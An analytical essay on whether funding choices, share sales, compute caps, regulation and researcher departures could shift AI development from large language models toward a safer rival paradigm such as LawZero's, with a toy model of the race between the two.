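Governments provide too little of the leading companies' funding to hurt them by withdrawing it, but they have enough money to change a rival's prospects. The US administration requested $112.9 billion for defence research and development in fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*. One per cent of that would be about five times Canada and Germany's combined commitment to LawZero. But most of the defence budget goes to weapons, and the request relied on $37.1 billion of supplementary money. Governments can also buy the technology they want developed, as the US Navy did with light-water reactors.

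Philanthropists may soon be able to spend more each year than DARPA. Anthropic's seven co-founders plan to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. With staff pledges, company contributions and a new fund that will hold 5 per cent of the shares, the total could reach $156 billion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Spending 5 per cent of that each year would come to $7.8 billion, almost twice DARPA's budget.

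The founders could give that money to any cause. But it is held as shares in a company that builds language models, so it is worth most if language models keep winning. If a rival paradigm began to overtake them, the founders would have less to donate to it. A foundation could avoid this by selling its shares early. The sale would take no money from Anthropic, but it would give the foundation cash to spend on B.

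Venture investors, who buy stakes in young companies, mattered more to A when its developers had few other sources of money. A venture fund's refusal to back Anthropic now would matter little beside an $81 billion public offering. The same fund could still decide whether a new company with an unusual design survives its first two years.

Cloud suppliers have more direct leverage because they control the computers. Ortutay reports that Anthropic has signed leases and other deals that commit it to spending $900 billion on computing and infrastructure in the coming years, including $70 billion in the next 12 months. Capacity is also scarce. Microsoft recently lowered its expected 2026 spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. If a large supplier cut off an AI developer, the developer might need months or years to replace what it lost.

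But suppliers earn a great deal from these customers, and a competitor would gladly take their business. Suppliers also don't need to choose between paradigms that use the same chips. In July 2026 the chip maker Nvidia donated computing to LawZero while continuing to sell to the companies whose approach LawZero criticises.

### Why selling shares removes no money

Anthropic sold about 956 million new shares in its offering at $83 each and received about $79 billion before fees. Existing holders sold another 24 million shares and received $2 billion. When the shares later trade on the stock exchange, the buyer pays the seller, so a pension fund that sells its shares because it thinks language models are dangerous doesn't change how much money Anthropic has.

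The sale could still affect the company indirectly, as the finance professors Berk and van Binsbergen (2025) explain in *The Impact of Impact Investing*. One way is for the new owners to demand safer behaviour, but this is unlikely because those who sell for ethical reasons probably care more about safety than those who buy from them.

The other way is through the share price. If many investors sell, the price falls until others are willing to hold the extra shares. New shares then raise less money, and the company has to offer investors a higher return. That higher return would discourage it from building another data centre.

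Berk and van Binsbergen calculated the size of the extra return, which depends on how much of the market's wealth ethical investors hold, what fraction of companies they avoid, and how closely the shares of avoided companies move with the rest. Ethical investors held less than 2 per cent of American stock market wealth and avoided about a quarter of companies. The two groups of shares moved so closely together that other investors needed only a small extra return to swap one for the other.

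The return investors required rose by 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points. On a $1 billion data centre, they would want an extra $44,000 a year. Ethical investors would need over 80 per cent of the market to have a significant effect. Berk and van Binsbergen also found little effect on a company's share price when a well-known ethical index added or dropped it.

Their figure may be too low for AI. If some investors avoid only AI companies, the others have to hold more AI shares, which tend to rise and fall together, and they might want a higher return for the added risk. But even an effect ten times as large would add only $440,000 a year to the cost of that $1 billion data centre.

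Refusing to buy new shares withholds money from the company, but other buyers can provide it instead. Anthropic first offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78, which would have raised at most $64 billion. Demand was strong enough that the offering grew by about $17 billion.

Berk and van Binsbergen think investors have more influence if they buy shares and vote, or if they fund worthwhile projects that would otherwise lose money. Voting gives shareholders little influence at Anthropic, because a separate trust can elect or remove a majority of the board. LawZero fits the second suggestion fairly well. If no profit-seeking investor will fund a design, a donor who funds it has probably caused the work to happen.

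### The fall in AI shares

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite index dropped 5.5 per cent on 5 November. A falling share price can make a company's next funding round more expensive, though the company keeps the money it has already raised. Ortutay reports that several technology companies had abandoned plans to sell shares and that borrowing costs had risen, partly because lenders feared that AI companies had taken on too much debt.

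The largest companies have less spare cash than they did. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together had $62 billion in free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investments, in the year to September. That was 70 per cent less than a year earlier. In the latest quarter, free cash flow was negative at all of them except Microsoft. If they want to spend more in 2027, they may have to borrow some of the money, which would give lenders a chance to set conditions.

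Lenders worry about repayment, not about which approach is easier to align. A general retreat from AI would also hurt rivals, most of which have no profits and few customers. Anthropic completed its record offering two weeks after the Nasdaq's fall, so the best-known developers could still raise money when weaker companies could not. A much larger retreat would delay A but might end B.

### A model of the race

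A small model can show how much money it would take to change the winner. The numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real pair of approaches. A needs 5 more years to reach maturity and B needs 9, and B has 5 per cent of A's budget. If an approach's budget changes, the time it needs becomes

new time = old time × (new budget ÷ old budget)^(−*k*).

Halving the time takes four times the money when *k* is 0.5, but about ten times when *k* is 0.3, because money can't speed up some steps. The table shows how many years A and B need at each value.

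| What happens to the money | *k* = 0.5: A | *k* = 0.5: B | *k* = 0.3: A | *k* = 0.3: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5.0 | 9.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| Funder withdraws 10% of A's budget | 5.3 | 9.0 | 5.2 | 9.0 |
| Funder moves that 10% to B | 5.3 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 6.5 |
| Funder moves it to B, and others replace half of A's loss | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 6.5 |
| B gets the same amount in new money, and A loses nothing | 5.0 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 6.5 |

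Withdrawal alone has little effect. A loses a tenth of its budget, arrives about three months late and still beats B by almost four years. To make B win this way, the funder would have to remove 69 per cent of A's budget if *k* is 0.5, or 86 per cent if *k* is 0.3.

Redirection does much better because B starts so small. Moving a tenth of A's budget to B triples B's budget, and B wins by about four weeks. But this holds only if *k* is above 0.49, and B loses again if other funders replace half of what A lost.

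The cut also does little to help B win. With *k* at 0.5, B can win without any cut if it gets new money equal to 11.2 per cent of A's budget. If the money comes out of A's budget, 9.6 per cent is enough. Taking it from A therefore reduces the amount needed by only about a seventh, so most funders, who can't cut A's budget, are at only a small disadvantage.

However, B would need a lot of money, because its total budget has to reach about 16 per cent of A's. If A's budget is the $730 billion that the four technology companies plan to spend, B needs $118 billion a year. If only a tenth of that spending advances A, B needs $11.8 billion a year. Anthropic's charitable pledges might one day provide $7.8 billion a year, which would cover two thirds of that smaller sum.

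Under the same two assumptions, DARPA could do little by withdrawing funding. Even if it had spent its entire budget on A and then stopped, A would be only about five days late using the larger figure for A's budget, and about eight weeks late using the smaller one, with *k* at 0.5.

The model fails for large budget changes. Suppose B needs nine years on $200 million a year, and DARPA puts its entire budget into B. B's funding then rises more than twentyfold, and the formula cuts nine years to less than two. That is implausible because B would first have to hire and train people, and some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

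It also treats A and B as separate, although Scientist AI would use deep learning and ARIA expects to rely on the leading companies' models. If half of A's delay carried over to B, B would need 5.3 years after the redirection and A would still arrive about three weeks earlier.

### Arguments for trying

Funders can practice differential technology development, as Sandbrink and colleagues recommend it, without stopping any technology for good. A safer substitute that arrives before a risky technology may make the risky one unnecessary, and a protective technology that arrives first may leave people better prepared for it. Public research funders have to choose among proposals anyway, and if they ignore the risks, their money will tend to go to whatever is already succeeding.

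The formal case for subsidies comes from climate economics. In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), Daron Acemoglu and colleagues modelled an economy that can produce the same goods with clean or dirty technology. Research on each technology builds on earlier research on the same one, so scientists are drawn to whichever is more advanced. Without intervention, dirty technology keeps its lead. A subsidy can draw scientists into clean research until clean technology catches up, and after that they stay without the subsidy.

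The subsidy can be temporary only if clean technology is a good enough replacement for dirty technology. Delay makes the policy more expensive because the knowledge gap between the two keeps growing. The best policy in the model combines the subsidy, which addresses that gap, with a carbon tax to address present pollution.

One important part of the argument carries over to AI, namely that funders should pay for B early and stop once it can compete. But buyers want systems that act, so a predictor without goals may be a poor replacement for an agent. If so, the subsidy would have to be permanent. Another difference is that governments can charge for carbon by the tonne, while nobody has a comparable unit for misalignment.

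### The costs of slowing one approach

Slowing one approach has downsides besides the risk of picking the wrong target. A permanent loss matters much more than a short delay.

In the model's redirection case with *k* at 0.5, the first mature system arrives 0.2 years later than it otherwise would. Suppose such a system provides a fixed benefit each year, and a disaster would destroy 50 years of that benefit. The delay loses 0.2 years of benefit, so it is worthwhile if choosing B lowers the chance of disaster by more than 0.2 ÷ 50, or 0.4 percentage points. People who think the risk from A is 10 per cent will consider the delay a small sacrifice, while people who think it is one in a thousand will consider it wasteful, because B could lower the risk by at most 0.1 percentage points.

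Now suppose B is also permanently 5 per cent less useful than A. Over 50 years that loses another 2.5 years' benefit, so B has to lower the risk by more than 5 percentage points. A funder therefore needs to know both how useful and how safe B will be, but it doesn't know either when B is an immature approach.

Foreign developers may continue with A, as foreign laboratories continued stem cell research when the United States restricted funding for it. Supporters of a fast American programme often make this argument about China, and American companies make a similar one about each other. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Bengio rejects both arguments because no country or company is prepared to build such systems safely. That is a good reason for all of them to slow down, but it doesn't solve the problem of one that slows down alone. In the model, B loses its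 narrow victory if foreign money replaces just half of the funding A loses.

Withdrawing funding may also make work on A more secret. Research councils usually expect scientists to publish, while companies can keep results to themselves, and a funder that leaves can no longer ask for access or attach conditions. This objection was stronger when universities did most of the advanced work. Companies now do so much of it privately that withdrawing public grants would add little secrecy.

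People who lose their funding also keep what they know. Former leaders of OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021 and built the same general kind of system, and within five years the company was one of OpenAI's main competitors. If a funding cut broke up a laboratory working on A, its researchers might likewise start new companies or join existing ones, and spread the approach instead of ending it.

### Regulation

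A regulation can bind a developer no matter who funds its work, which is why legal bans on stem cell research had a clearer effect than the American funding limit. But a national rule doesn't cover developers abroad, which is one argument for an international regulator. In October 2026, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and about 400 other scientists called for one, and for security breaches involving AI to be made public (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

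A regulator could require the same evidence of safety from every system above a certain level of capability, without choosing a paradigm. If A were harder to align, its developers would have to spend more to produce the evidence, and B would gain an advantage without anyone having to predict it. In effect, the rule would work like the carbon tax in Acemoglu's model.

Nobody yet knows how to produce strong evidence for a very capable system. A rule that accepted weak evidence would not slow A, but demanding proof might stop every approach. Bengio also doubts that governments will act in time, even though the companies ask for regulation.

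### Limits on computing power

A cap on computing power is easier to define than a ban on a paradigm, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity without deciding what kind of AI a company is building. A cap would first affect the approach that uses the most computing power, which is currently large-scale deep learning.

In the model, if each budget is spent entirely on computing and *k* is 0.5, capping computing at half of A's present level means A takes 7.1 years instead of 5. B is far below the cap and still needs 9 years, so A wins. B wins only if the cap is below 31 per cent of A's present level. The cap must also stay in place, and it would restrict B too if B later needed that much computing. LawZero says it needs high-performance computing to train and test its system at scale.

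American states may impose a crude limit for other reasons. Ortutay reports that Texas and Georgia have just elected governors who promised to stop data centre construction after a public backlash. Companies could build elsewhere, so the two states could probably raise costs and cause delays but not set a firm cap. The limit would also apply to data centres for Scientist AI.

### Refusing to work

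In an October 2026 article, Bengio asked researchers at the leading companies, some of whom he had trained, to leave if they put safety first. He said that LawZero and similar groups lacked time and people, so he was asking researchers to redirect their labour as well as withdraw it.

Skilled people may be harder to replace than money. A company that loses a lender can find another in weeks, but researchers who have spent years training large models know things that are not in any paper. If many of them left at once, their employers would have to slow some of their work.

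A few departures have much less effect. AFP's *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) reports that a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic left the industry in September 2026, accusing both companies of "playing with our lives". Bengio identifies him as Jacob Coxon and quotes him describing colleagues who had accepted that the race would happen and tried to make their own part of it as safe as possible. Each of them could reason correctly that one person's departure would not stop the company, so they stayed.

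The appeal also has the same weakness as selling shares. The people most likely to leave are those who worry most about safety, and their replacements will probably worry less. Bengio acknowledges that staff have real reasons to stay, including access to information and resources that outsiders lack, but he thinks the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough.

Whether a researcher should leave depends partly on where they go next. Fifty experienced people would be a minor loss to companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but a large gain for an organization like LawZero, which began with a staff of 15.
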